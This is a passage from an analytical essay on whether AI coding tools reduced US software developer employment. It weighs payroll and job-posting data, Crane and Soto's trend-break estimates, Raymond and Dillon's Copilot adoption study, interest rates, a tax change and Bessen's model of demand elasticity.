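Job advertisements also shifted towards experienced workers. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site, found that in early 2025 US postings for senior and managerial tech jobs were 19% below their pre-pandemic level, while those with standard or junior titles were 34% below. Between the second quarters of 2022 and 2025, the share of postings listing at least five years' experience rose from 37% to 42%. Most of that increase came from a fall in the share listing two to four years.

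The partial recovery since then has mostly gone to senior people. Senior roles made up 71% of the growth in software postings from May 2025 to May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title made up 37% (some jobs are in both groups), according to Indeed Hiring Lab. But this growth was about as senior as the existing postings. Indeed Hiring Lab reported that 69.3% of all software postings in the first quarter of 2026 were senior and only 4.5% were entry-level. Beginners lost little further share of postings during the recovery and regained none.

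From 2019 to 2025, the senior share of tech postings rose by 9 points, while the mid-level share fell by 7.7 points and the entry-level share by just over one. Relative to their size, the two lower levels may have lost about equally, since entry-level jobs lost almost a fifth of their share and mid-level jobs a bit more if tech as a whole had the same mix as software development. Indeed counts up to one year of experience as entry-level and two to four years as mid-level, so most developers aged 22 to 25 belong to one of these two levels.

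Unemployment among computing graduates is weaker evidence, although newspapers quoted it widely in 2025. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York put it at 6.1% for recent graduates in computer science and 7.5% in computer engineering, against 3.0% in art history. The figures are for 2023, before the release of the models that prompted Yegge's forecast. Art history graduates were also far more likely to be in jobs that don't require a degree, so their lower unemployment rate did not mean they were doing better.

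### Scoring the forecast

Yegge gave no measure for "less marketable". A fair test is whether employers had fewer young developers, and no fewer older ones, by the end of 2025, when his 18 months ran out. He was right according to the payroll data, and the job advertisements also support his forecast. The size of the national fall is less certain than its direction, because nobody publishes a reliable national count of developers by single years of age.

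He gets less credit for his explanation. The number of young developers was already falling in late 2022, a year and a half before GPT-4o, so the improvement he described can't explain the early decline. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the declines in exposed jobs become statistically significant only in 2024 with the fullest set of controls, and other causes probably account for the earlier ones. The 2024 timing fits his account better, but in June 2024 he was partly describing a slump that had probably begun without AI.

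His broader claims were less accurate. He was wrong that 2024 would be a bad year for juniors in every field, because employment of people aged 22 to 25 grew in less exposed occupations. Models also did not write nearly all code within 18 months. Even at Google, their share was about half in the autumn of 2025. The title was wrong too, since four in five of the young developers' jobs still exist. In 2025, after the period covered here, Dario Amodei made a stronger forecast, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The 11% fall in exposed jobs is much smaller than that.

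The 2023 view that AI helps beginners most was right about their speed on set tasks, but so far it has been wrong as a forecast that they would become more valuable to employers.

### Right about the mix, wrong about the total

A large fall among young developers barely affects the total, because there are few of them. People aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of all workers in the dashboard's sample in November 2022. If 10 of every 100 developers were that young, a 20% fall would leave 8. If the number of older developers rose from 90 to 93, the total would still rise to 101, the same 1% growth as in the official count between 2023 and 2025.

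Forecasts about the mix of younger and older developers are also easier to get right. A forecast of the total, like Mann's, needs an estimate of growth without AI, and interest rates or weak demand can make that estimate wrong. They have much less effect on whether young developers fare worse than older ones, since both groups face the same economy. A general hiring slump even makes that outcome more likely, because people entering work depend on new vacancies more than people who already have jobs.

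Forecasts of total developer jobs were of little use to beginners, who most needed a forecast. In 2023, Josh Comeau wrote to reassure beginners that developer jobs would survive, and his forecast is on track so far. But those jobs have mostly gone to people who already had the experience that beginners lacked.

### Fewer juniors now, fewer seniors later

Yegge warned that software could end up like COBOL, where companies have no younger developers to replace the ones who retire. Such a shortage is easy to miss because it appears years after junior hiring falls. For example, an industry might need 100 new senior developers a year and get them by hiring 125 juniors, of whom 80% are still there five years later. If it cut junior hiring by a fifth in 2023, to 100 a year, the shortage would begin in 2028, when only 80 new seniors would be available. By the end of 2032 it would be 100 seniors short,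 and hiring more juniors that year would not help until 2037.

Individual employers have little reason to prevent this, because a firm that trains a junior pays the cost at once, and a competitor can hire the trained developer a few years later. Indeed Hiring Lab also expects the full effects of reduced junior hiring to take years to appear, and notes that people who start work in a weak job market can earn less for up to a decade.

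The shortage of senior developers depends on firms still needing them in the 2030s. If agents learn to judge designs in addition to writing code, firms will need fewer people to check their work, and the missing juniors will matter less to employers, though not to the people who never got a start. Early experiments suggest that firms might also be able to train beginners faster with the same tools. Salesforce's drive to recruit graduates is one sign of renewed interest in beginners. If other firms follow, the increase in hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds would appear in payroll records within a year or two, long before any shortage of seniors.

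## How much of the hiring slowdown AI caused

The number of young developers was already falling in late 2022, before employers could have replaced many people with AI, so something else slowed hiring first and AI then added to it. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, attribute between 10% and 51% of the fall in technical hiring at large firms from 2022 to 2024 to one tool, GitHub Copilot. The range is wide because the estimate depends on how firms would have behaved without Copilot.

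AI's effect on employment is the difference between the actual number of jobs and the number there would have been without AI. Suppose an occupation grows from 100,000 jobs to 103,000 in three years. If it would have reached 115,000 without AI, AI reduced employment by 12,000 jobs even though the occupation grew. If a recession would otherwise have cut it to 95,000, AI added 8,000. The 1% rise in US developer jobs from 2023 to 2025 could reflect either a negative or a positive effect of AI. Economists have to estimate employment without AI from something they can observe, such as an earlier trend, other workers in the same industries, or firms that adopted AI later.

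### Who counts as a coder

Crane and Soto (2026), two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, made the best-known national estimate in *AI and Coder Employment*. They counted as coders everyone in an occupation where O*NET rates the importance of programming above 2.76 on a scale from 1 to 5. Software developers make up 37% of the group, computer scientists and web developers 33%, and computer programmers 8%. The rest include network administrators, physicists and people who program machine tools. IT managers, rated 2.75, are excluded.

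The rating for software developers is a judgement call because O*NET doesn't provide one. A rating inferred from O*NET's list of developers' tasks was only 2.28, because the list mentions coding in passing. Crane and Soto set it to 4 after reading how developers described their own work in a 2018 census survey, where answers such as "write code" were common. This choice did not produce the estimated slowdown, which is larger when developers are left out.

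### A break in the trend

Crane and Soto used 133 months of the household survey, up to January 2026, and scaled the counts to match employers' payroll totals. They then fitted this equation:

ln e(t) = α + β₁·post(t) + β₂·t + β₃·post(t)·t

Here e is the number of coders in month t, and post is 1 from November 2022 and 0 before. β₂ is the growth rate before ChatGPT, β₃ is the change in that rate afterwards, and β₁ allows for a one-off jump. They ran the regression for all industries, then separately for industries where more than 10% of workers are coders and for the rest.

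| Industries | Growth a year before | Change | Growth a year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.9% | −3.9 points | 1.0% |
| Coder-heavy | 6.1% | −6.2 points | −0.1% |
| Others | 3.9% | −2.0 points | 1.9% |

Coder employment kept growing after ChatGPT's release but was flat in coder-heavy industries. However, a simple before-and-after comparison attributes everything that changed around November 2022 to ChatGPT. About a third of coders work in computer systems design, an industry that mostly writes software for other companies. If those companies cut their budgets, coders would suffer whether or not AI existed.

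### Change within industries and between them

To separate the two, Crane and Soto split the growth of an occupation into two parts:

growth of coders = Σ sᵢ(cᵢ − gᵢ) + Σ sᵢgᵢ

For each industry i, s is the share of all coders who work there, c is the growth in its number of coders, and g is the growth in its total staff. The first sum is the change *within* industries, which comes from employers using more or fewer coders relative to other staff. The second sum is the change *between* industries, which is how coder employment would have changed if every industry had kept its proportion of coders constant.

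Suppose 60 coders work at software firms and 40 at banks. Over a year, software firms' total staff shrinks by 5% and banks' grows by 5%. The software firms cut their coders by 10%, to 54, and the banks still have 40. Coder employment falls by 6%, from 100 to 94.

- Between: 0.6 × (−5%) + 0.4 × 5% = −1%
- Within: 0.6 × (−10% + 5%) + 0.4 × (0% − 5%) = −5%

Industry growth explains the loss of one job. The other five were lost because coders became a smaller share of staff in both industries. The banks fired nobody but account for two of those five, because they grew without hiring any coders.

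Crane and Soto estimated month by month how coder employment would have changed if it had grown at the same rate as the industries that employ coders. They excluded coders from each industry's growth rate, because cuts in coder jobs would otherwise lower this counterfactual too. Relative to the counterfactual, coder growth slowed by 3.2 percentage points a year after ChatGPT's release. Without this adjustment, the slowdown was 3.9 points, so slower growth in the industries that employ coders explains only about 0.7 points of it. In coder-heavy industries, it explains 2.7 of the 6.2 points.

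A slowdown of 3 points a year over three years amounts to roughly 500,000 coder jobs that would otherwise have existed. Crane and Soto do not claim that AI eliminated these jobs. Many would-be coders would have found work in other occupations, some of which may now include coding, and the method does not count any jobs that AI creates by making the economy more productive. Employers may also have hired fewer coders because they expected AI to save labour, before it had saved any.

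### How firm the estimate is

The estimate holds up when Crane and Soto leave out parts of the data. It is 3.0 points without the pandemic months, 4.4 without 2022 and 2023, and 4.3 without computer systems design. The fifth of jobs least exposed to AI showed no comparable slowdown, except for a drop of about 1 point in the check without 2022 and 2023.

The 3-point estimate is much less steady when the definition of a coder changes. With a group 25% larger, it drops to 1.9 points and is no longer statistically significant. With a group half the size, it is 1.2 points, and if 2022 and 2023 are also left out, growth speeds up. Crane and Soto reply that they chose the group carefully and would not expect the result to survive changes to it. That is a fair point about a noisy survey, but it also means the estimate depends partly on which workers they counted as coders. Including coders when calculating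 their industries' growth lowers the 3-point estimate to 2.2 points.

The timing also makes it harder to attribute the slowdown to AI. When Crane and Soto tested for a break without fixing its date in advance, they found one in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. They suspect that the end of the pandemic distorted the estimated date of a later change. On their chart, the gap between coder employment and the counterfactual widens substantially only in mid-2024, which is a more plausible date for an effect of AI. They also found no break in coders' average pay in 2022, but a shift towards older, better-paid workers could hide one.

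Crane and Soto tested the method on census data from 1980 to 2012. It attributed the decline of sewing machine operators mostly to their industry, as the textile trade moved abroad, and the decline of telephone operators to something specific to the occupation. The number of bank tellers was flat from about 1980, but it would have grown dramatically if tellers had kept their share of banking jobs. The method correctly detects that cash machines replaced some of tellers' work, but not that the machines also made branches cheaper to open, which created teller jobs. If AI makes software cheaper and software firms expand as a result, the method would likewise count that gain as ordinary industry growth, so the 3 points are not AI's net effect.

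Another limit is that the method can detect a shock to an occupation without identifying its cause. For data entry clerks, it finds a large shock from the 1990s, which may have come from the internet or from employers moving the work abroad.

### Interest rates and the hiring boom

The US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from 0.08% to 5.33% over about 18 months, starting in March 2022. Software spending is sensitive to interest rates because a company pays for software now and earns the money back later. *Good Night, and Good Luck* (Pallás, 2026), a blog post based on Indeed's data, dates the peak of US software job postings to 28 February 2022, two weeks before the first rate rise. By the day ChatGPT was released, postings had fallen 39% from that peak, which was 53% of their eventual fall.

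AI can't have caused that first half, but the second half is less clear. Software postings peaked at 2.3 times their pre-pandemic level and were still about 40% above it when ChatGPT appeared. About three quarters of the whole fall only reversed the boom. The last quarter took postings below their pre-pandemic level and came entirely after ChatGPT appeared, when AI, high interest rates and overstaffed employers were all plausible causes.

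Two other studies also date the deterioration before ChatGPT. One of them, *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026), examined 238 million US job advertisements and found that vacancies in the most AI-exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022. It also argues that employers could not have reorganised so fast, because almost half of the fall in jobs for young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, before OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT with security guarantees for companies. Iscenko and Curto Millet both work for Google, which sells AI and benefits if people blame something else for lost jobs. Their argument about speed is still convincing for 2023, but much less so for 2024 and later.

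The other study, *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026), uses unemployment benefit claims to calculate the monthly risk that workers in each broad occupation would be claiming. The risk is normally 20% to 80% lower in occupations exposed to AI than in others. That gap began to shrink in early 2022 and stopped shrinking after ChatGPT's launch, when an effect of AI should have grown. In the study's statistical model, the launch seems to have a large effect, but it explains almost nothing once exposed occupations are allowed to respond differently to interest rates.

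This is good evidence against a sudden shock in November 2022, but weaker evidence that AI had no effect on programmers. Interest rates rose once and stayed high, so the model can't easily separate their effect from that of anything else that began around the same time. Benefit claims also exclude people who were never hired. In California and Washington, home to much of the software industry, the risk in computer occupations rose after the launch, and Frank and colleagues accept that the timing doesn't rule out AI as a cause there.

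Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, addressed the argument that interest rates explain the slowdown, using data on how strongly each occupation's employment responds to them. On average, employment in AI-exposed jobs responds less than in other jobs, since the most sensitive jobs include construction. This makes interest rates a less likely explanation for the slowdown in exposed jobs generally, but an average over all of them is weak evidence about software jobs.

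The hiring boom fits the timing of the slowdown at least as well as AI does. According to Crane and Soto, total employment in coder-heavy industries grew 3.8% a year before the pandemic and 4.7% a year from early 2020 to October 2022, then shrank by 1% a year. Average growth from 2020 to mid-2025 was about what one would expect from the industries' earlier record, so the slowdown so far could be a correction after the boom. But that explanation weakens with each further year of decline, and Pallás reports that computer systems design had 2.36 million employees in September 2026, 5% fewer than in March 2023.

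The recovery in job postings is further evidence against AI having caused most of the slowdown. From May 2025 to October 2026, as coding agents spread, software postings rose 28% while postings for all jobs were flat. If AI had been the main cause of weak demand, software postings should have fallen further.

### The tax on developers' salaries

A less well-known alternative explanation is a change in US tax law. Until 2022, companies could immediately deduct all their spending on research and development, including most developers' pay. From 2022 they had to spread the deduction for domestic research over several years, with only 10% in the first. The Pragmatic Engineer gives the example of a firm that spends its entire $1 million in revenue on engineers. It would have had no taxable profit under the old rule, but under the new one it owed $189,000 in tax on $900,000 of taxable profit, with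 no money left to pay it. Quartz called the rule a "hidden accelerant" of technology layoffs.

Cowx, Lester and Nessa (2025), in *The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D*, found that the rule raised the share of profits that affected companies paid in tax by 11.9 percentage points on average. Research spending fell at companies that were research-intensive, short of cash or purely domestic. The most research-intensive companies cut about $12.2 billion in the first year. That was under 4% of all the research costs that US corporations deducted in 2021, which SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, puts at more than $327 billion. Another study, which Crane and Soto cite, used a broader sample and found no reduction in companies' own research.

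The tax rule's start date fits the fall in postings, and its end date nearly fits the recovery. Congress restored the full deduction in July 2025, about two months after postings began to rise. But the cut in research spending was small, so the rule was probably a minor cause of the national slowdown, though probably a real burden on small software firms. Nobody seems to have measured its effect on hiring directly.

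### What the industry control removes

Crane and Soto's control accounts for causes that reduce an industry's employment across all jobs, but not for causes that specifically affect coders, even if they are unrelated to AI.

| Rival cause | When it began | Does the control remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | March 2022 | Only if firms cut all kinds of staff alike |
| Correction of the hiring boom | Early 2022 | Only if firms had over-hired all kinds of staff alike |
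| Tax on research spending | January 2022 | Mostly not, since it falls on developers' pay |
| Moving work abroad | No clear date | No |

The condition about staff matters because a company facing 5% interest rates may cancel its new products first, so that developers lose their jobs, and keep the people who sell and support the old ones. Coders would then make up a smaller proportion of its staff, and the difference would look like a shock to the occupation despite the control. The same would happen if a company hired too many engineers in 2021 but the right number of accountants.

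Crane and Soto point out that the slowdown also appears, at 3.0 points, outside coder-heavy industries, where the tax rule should matter less. This weakens the tax explanation, though a bank's spending on its own developers can also count as research spending. The 3 points are best read as the combined effect of AI and anything else that affected coders more than their colleagues.

### Comparing firms that bought Copilot at different times

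Raymond and Dillon, of MIT and Microsoft Research, used the timing of contract reviews to separate Copilot's effect from most of these rival explanations. They studied 5,414 companies that already stored their code with GitHub and had regular contract reviews with it. GitHub had set the review dates before it began selling Copilot to companies in January 2023. Adding a product during a review is easier because the lawyers, security staff and buyers are already involved. A company with a review in February 2023 was therefore likely to adopt Copilot sooner than one with a review in November, for reasons unrelated to its hiring plans. Both faced the same interest rates and tax law.

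A year after their reviews, firms were about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for one, and they hired 7.6% fewer technical staff a month. Most firms would have made the same decision regardless of the review, so the difference must come from the minority that adopted Copilot because of it. Raymond and Dillon estimate that quarterly technical hiring at those firms fell by 29%. Reviews before Copilot went on sale had no such effect, and later reviews did not reduce hiring of accountants and other non-technical professionals.

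Departures did not rise, but hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, with no detectable fall for experienced ones. This supports Yegge's forecast better than the earlier comparisons of firms did. Raymond and Dillon also show why those comparisons disagreed. When they compared Copilot's buyers with other firms before and after ChatGPT, the buyers' technical hiring fell by 10.1% while their technical workforce grew by 6.7%. The buyers had hired more heavily in the boom, so data from the same firms could appear to show that AI either destroys or creates jobs.

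Average technical hiring per firm fell from 55.3 people a quarter in 2022 to 39.2 in 2024. The share of that fall attributable to Copilot depends on which firms the estimate applies to.

| Assumption | Hires lost per firm each quarter | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Every firm responds like the average reviewed firm | 1.7 | 10% |
| Copilot affected only firms that adopted because of a review | 3 | 19% |
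| Copilot affected every adopter as much as those firms | 8.1 | 51% |

The two lower figures are probably too low, because they give little or no weight to firms that bought Copilot on their own initiative. The highest depends on the assumption that these firms cut hiring as much as reluctant buyers did, which nobody has tested. All three leave out people whom other companies hired instead. They also cover only Copilot, up to mid-2025, so they miss most of the effect of coding agents.

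This result can be roughly compared with Crane and Soto's. The average firm in the sample has about 1,040 technical staff. An adopter that hired 16 fewer people every quarter, as the 29% implies, would have about 6% fewer technical staff after a year than it otherwise would. If half of firms adopted, the average shortfall would be about 3%, close to the 3 points a year in the national data. But the match may be a coincidence, because the effect built up gradually and Raymond and Dillon detected no change in technical headcount in the first year.

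### Layoffs blamed on AI

Layoffs attract far more attention than unfilled vacancies. Narayanan and Kapoor examined three announcements from 2026 and found that the public explanation did not hold up in any of them.

In February the payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI was "enabling a new way of working" with smaller teams, and cited recent improvements in the models. Critics replied that Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. A data scientist who quit said she had seen "very limited gains in productivity" from the AI tools.

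Snap, the maker of Snapchat, laid off about 1,000 people in April. Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, gave AI as the main reason and said AI generated 65% of the company's new code. An activist investor had been demanding cost cuts, and Snap had lost money every year since it went public in 2017. About 150 of the jobs were in its augmented reality division and covered many kinds of work. If AI had been the reason, one would expect cuts among programmers across the company.

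In May the accounting-software company Intuit announced 3,000 job cuts alongside deals with Anthropic and OpenAI, and reporters connected the two. Its chief executive denied that AI had played any part, and said the company was thinning out its management and shedding jobs devoted to coordination.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI won't replace software engineers, so they had a reason to look for other motives for the layoffs. They say they found such motives in every case they examined. Their evidence is strong on Snap and Intuit. At Block, financial pressure and AI could both have mattered, since a company that has to cut jobs may cut more of them if its founder believes AI can make up for the lost staff. Whatever the cause, the three companies cut about 8,000 jobs in all, which would be 0.14% of US coders even if every job had belonged to a coder.

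Official notices give an even lower count. In March 2025 New York became the first US state to ask employers filing notice of a mass layoff to tick a box if AI was a reason. More than 160 companies filed in the first full year, and none ticked it. By late May 2026 one company, Nespresso, had ticked it, for 46 workers out of about 25,000. An employer that praises AI to investors may prefer not to blame it on a government form, so the true share is probably higher than 0.2%. The form also doesn't cover jobs that companies never advertised, where Raymond and Dillon found the effect.

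### Cutting jobs before the AI works

In surveys, managers report both exaggerating AI's role in job cuts and making cuts because of it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite one in which 59% of US hiring managers admitted emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounds better than financial trouble. In another, of more than 1,000 executives worldwide, 21% said they had made large cuts "in anticipation of" AI and 39% smaller ones. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they were already using.

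Narayanan and Kapoor treat the gap between 21% and 2% as a sign that executives have fallen for a false story. The gap is also evidence that AI can cause job losses before it does any of the work. If an employer would have kept the workers it let go had it never heard of generative AI, the technology caused the losses, even though no chatbot replaced anyone. Economists would not call this displacement, and it is easier to reverse, because an employer has to hire again if AI falls short of its expectations.

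Other surveys give reason to doubt the 21%. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?* (2026) reports that only 5% of firms told the Census Bureau that AI had affected their employment, with equal numbers reporting gains and losses. In a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, 80% of executives said that AI had not yet changed their headcount or productivity. Frank and colleagues also cite an experiment in which employers saw evidence of what AI could do. The employers raised their estimates of how much white-collar work it could automate but did not change their hiring plans.

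## Why writing the code did not remove the jobs, and when it could

By 2025, output per US software developer was about 6% above its earlier trend. A gain that small could not have removed many jobs, however much of the code AI wrote. Larger gains could remove jobs or create them, depending on how much more software customers buy when it gets cheaper, how much of a developer's work AI takes over and how quickly employers adjust. If AI can do the whole job for less than people cost, higher demand for software will no longer protect the jobs.

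### What cheaper software does to jobs

Comeau and Mann both expected faster programmers to bring in more orders for software. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019), James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, gives a simple model of when the extra orders outweigh the labour saved. He built it to explain employment in manufacturing.

In the model, output equals output per worker, A, times the number of workers, L. Competition pushes the price p down to the labour cost of one unit, which is the wage w divided by A. If D(p) is the amount customers buy at that price, then

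L = D(p)/A, with p = w/A

If the price elasticity of demand, ε, is constant, multiplying output per worker by A multiplies the number of jobs by

A^(ε − 1)

Suppose AI makes programmers 25% more productive, so A is 1.25. The same amount of software takes 20% fewer people and costs 20% less. With an elasticity of 0.25, the value Mann used, customers buy about 6% more software and jobs fall 15% (0.8 × 1.06 = 0.85). With an elasticity of 1, they buy 25% more and the number of jobs stays the same. With an elasticity of 1.5, they buy 40% more and jobs rise 12%.

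These results depend on several assumptions:

- Employers pass the whole saving on to customers. If they keep it as profit, customers buy no more than before and jobs fall 20%.
- Wages stay fixed. If developers' pay rises as fast as their productivity, software gets no cheaper.
- Pay is the only cost. If it is half the cost of software and the other half stays the same, a 25% gain cuts the price by only 10%. With an elasticity of 1.5, jobs then fall 6% instead of rising 12%.
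- AI helps people do the work, and every piece of software still needs some human labour.

Good estimates of the elasticity of demand for software are scarce, but a rough one can be calculated from Bessen's 2026 report for TPRI. It estimates that real output per developer grew 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025, while total software output grew about 9.3% a year. If the 9.3% rate applies to the whole period, total output rose about sevenfold and output per developer 2.5-fold. The elasticity would then be about 2.1 (ln 7/ln 2.5) if prices fell exactly as fast as productivity rose and nothing else increased demand. The true figure is probably lower, because smartphones, cloud computing and rising incomes also increased demand.

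The 6% gain by 2025 comes from the same data. Three years of 6.0% annual growth instead of 3.9% leave output per developer about 6% higher than it would otherwise have been. Bessen calls the recent figures only suggestive, and they depend on how statisticians adjust software prices for quality. The next table applies the formula to that gain and to larger ones.

| Output per developer, compared with before | Jobs if elasticity is 0.25 | Jobs if 1 | Jobs if 1.5 |
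|---|---|---|---|
| 1.06 times (the gain over trend by 2025) | −4% | 0% | +3% |
| 1.25 times (Mann's estimate) | −15% | 0% | +12% |
| 1.82 times (coding takes 45% of the week and becomes instant) | −36% | 0% | +35% |
| 3.64 times (AI also halves the time for everything else) | −62% | 0% | +91% |

In the first row, jobs change by only 3% or 4% whichever elasticity is right. The hiring boom and its aftermath changed developer employment by more than that, so the official counts up to 2025 can't show whether demand for software is elastic. They also can't show what a much larger gain would do to jobs.

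Bessen is more confident. Output per developer rose 150% between 2003 and 2025 while employment grew, and he finds it hard to see why a further 50% gain from AI would not increase jobs. But the earlier gain took 22 years, which gave people time to invent new uses for software. Demand may not keep up if a 50% gain comes in two or three years.

### Cloth, steel and cars

Demand can also become less elastic over time. Bessen estimated the elasticity for three American industries, early and late in their history.

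| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Output per worker in cotton cloth rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but consumption rose a hundredfold, so mills hired more people. Later productivity gains cut jobs. The American woven-cloth industry employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, although imports caused some of the later losses.

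In Bessen's explanation, buyers value some uses of a product more than others. When cloth is expensive, people buy only the clothes they need most. When the price falls, they also buy cloth for many new uses, such as curtains. Once cloth is cheap enough for nearly every use, further price cuts increase sales only a little.

The same thing could happen to software. Suppose buyers value 100 possible programs at $1,000, $2,000 and so on up to $100,000. A programmer costs $100,000 a year, and buyers order every program worth more than its price.

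| Programmer's time per program | Price | Programs ordered | Programmers employed | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 years | $80,000 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.5 years | $50,000 | 50 | 25 | 1 |
| 0.2 years | $20,000 | 80 | 16 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 years | $5,000 | 95 | 5 | 0.05 |

Employment rises from 16 to 25 and then falls to 5, although each step is the same kind of improvement. Bessen's version of this model fits the history of all three industries closely. The model leaves out new products that create new uses, and software has produced such products for decades.

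Narayanan and Kapoor argue that demand for software is far from its limit. Farm machinery destroyed farm jobs because people can eat only so much, but the amount of software has grown a millionfold, and a modern car runs on about a hundred million lines of code. The evidence from consumer apps is less encouraging. Demirer and colleagues found that total use of new apps did not rise and that a growing share of them failed to reach even a modest audience. They could not tell whether the extra apps were poor or whether users needed more time to find them.

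Narayanan and Kapoor reply that apps compete for a fixed amount of people's attention, whereas companies still have many processes they could automate. That is a good reason not to apply the app results to all software, since most developers work on other kinds of software. But they have no measurements to support it, because nobody has comparable data on software that companies build for themselves.

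AI can also remove demand for a product without doing the work of the people who make it. Bessen found that of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, automation had eliminated only one, the elevator operator. Telegraph operators also disappeared, but because people stopped sending telegrams. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern at the homework-help company Chegg and the programming forum Stack Overflow, which laid off staff after AI began answering their users' questions.

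### Deciding what to build and answering for it

The demand model takes the gain in output per developer as given. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, explain why that gain has been small. In their June 2026 essay, they divide software work into three layers, which they call a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich":

- **Decide:** working out the problem, specifying what the software should do and planning it.
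- **Execute:** designing the program and writing the code.
- **Deliver:** testing, checking, connecting it to other systems and maintaining it, and answering for the result.

They think AI has already removed most of the human time from the middle layer and left the others largely unchanged. Each outer layer also requires a person who understands the program, the business and its customers. The engineer Fred Brooks made a similar argument 40 years ago in the essay *No Silver Bullet*. He wrote that better tools remove the difficulties caused by clumsy technology, but not the difficulty of specifying exactly what a program should do.

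Their evidence includes the gap between code and releases that Demirer and colleagues measured, and SWE-chat, a collection of logs from open-source developers working with agents. In SWE-chat, only 44% of the code agents produced reached the developers' commits. Developers most often asked agents to explain existing code (19% of requests), ahead of writing new code (13%). When developers left agents largely unsupervised, the resulting commits introduced security holes at nine times the rate of human work. The developers volunteered to share their logs, so they may not be typical.

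Evidence from hiring also supports the argument. Raymond and Dillon found that after firms adopted Copilot, they hired technical staff into jobs that involved less coding on average. They also measured a fall in junior hiring, but it did not extend to people who run systems and infrastructure. Firms were cutting back on people whose work was mostly writing code.

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and claim that better AI won't remove the outer layers, for two reasons. Once AI can make a decision for every company, making it well gives no company an advantage, so people move on to harder decisions. And societies can choose, through law, professional norms and policy, to keep a person accountable for important software however good AI becomes. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, whose job is to control the machine that does the lifting.

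The argument about decisions holds only while people are better than AI at some decisions that matter to customers. If AI also became better at the harder decisions, a company would gain nothing by moving people to them. The argument about accountability doesn't depend on AI's weaknesses, but it doesn't imply any particular number of jobs. If one engineer can responsibly approve five changes a day, and better tests and more reliable models raise that to 20, the same output needs a quarter as many engineers.

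Some engineers already approve changes much faster than that. Fortune (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, as saying that he shipped 22 pull requests one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude. That leaves about 20 minutes for each in an eight-hour day. He was still responsible for the results, but one person was responsible for work that would once have occupied a team. Few developers work like this, and some of those changes may have been small.

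Demirer and colleagues' estimates suggest that autocomplete helped only with writing code, while agents also help at later stages. The clearest sign that AI is taking over decisions is Anthropic's estimate that Claude "led" over 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic sells Claude and devised the measure, and research is not ordinary software work. Even so, such a rapid change makes it risky to assume that people will continue to decide what to do.

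### Delay inside firms

AI coding tools can raise productivity only if developers use them, and adoption is slower at big companies because staff can use only software that has passed security and legal checks. In Raymond and Dillon's data, 62% of the large GitHub customers had bought at least one subscription by June 2025, two and a half years after Copilot for companies went on sale. eWeek's *AI May Not Take Your Job — But It Might Take Your Salary* cites research by Imas and Shukla, which found that only half of engineers were using AI coding licences 18 months after their firms had bought them.

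Together, these figures suggest that about 31% of developers at such firms were using the tool. If each gained 26%, as in the company trials, average output would rise by about 8%, close to the 6% in Bessen's data. The calculation is rough because many developers used other tools, some without telling their employers, but it shows how a large gain for users can raise the industry's average output only slightly.

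Job losses take longer still. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that when a company dismisses developers, it pays severance, lowers morale, and loses the knowledge of its systems that people need to direct AI well. An employer can instead wait for developers to leave. If 8% leave each year and the employer replaces nobody, it will need almost three years to reduce their number by 20%.

Even an obsolete technology can keep people employed for years. Metaculus quotes one of its professional forecasters, Patrick Molgaard, on workers who process photographs. Their number halved between 2010 and 2015, a fall of about 13% a year, although digital cameras had already made most of the work unnecessary. The number of US computer programmers, whose work is mostly in the middle layer, fell at least as fast, by 13% in 2024 and 16% in 2025, but the number of developers did not fall that fast.

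Slow adoption postpones job losses but doesn't prevent them. Adoption may also be faster in software than in other work, because developers choose many of their own tools and face few legal barriers. In Metaculus' *What will the percent change in people employed as software developers*, forecasters list a short adoption lag as one reason to expect fewer jobs and cheaper software as a reason to expect more.

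### Wrong, or early?

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from the record that no level of AI capability will lead to mass layoffs. They argue that if coding is a small part of the job and AI already does most of it, even instant and perfect coding would change little. On this view, the forecasters of 2023 misunderstood what programmers do, and anyone who expects more capable models to eliminate most programming jobs is repeating their mistake.

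The other view is that those forecasters were right about where AI was heading but too early. In 2023, AI tools completed lines of code and answered questions. Agents that can finish tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day arrived only in 2025 and 2026, too late to show much in the newest employer count. We can therefore infer little about agents from the record of the early assistants, and nothing about systems that could also make decisions and check work.

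Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code was wrong on its date, but it came true at his own company about a year later. No employment forecast has yet come true late in this way, because total developer employment has not started to fall. People have been announcing the end of programming since 1959, and any of them could have said they were merely early. That excuse is worth taking seriously only if it comes with a new date and a reason why the obstacle will go away.

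### When AI can do every task

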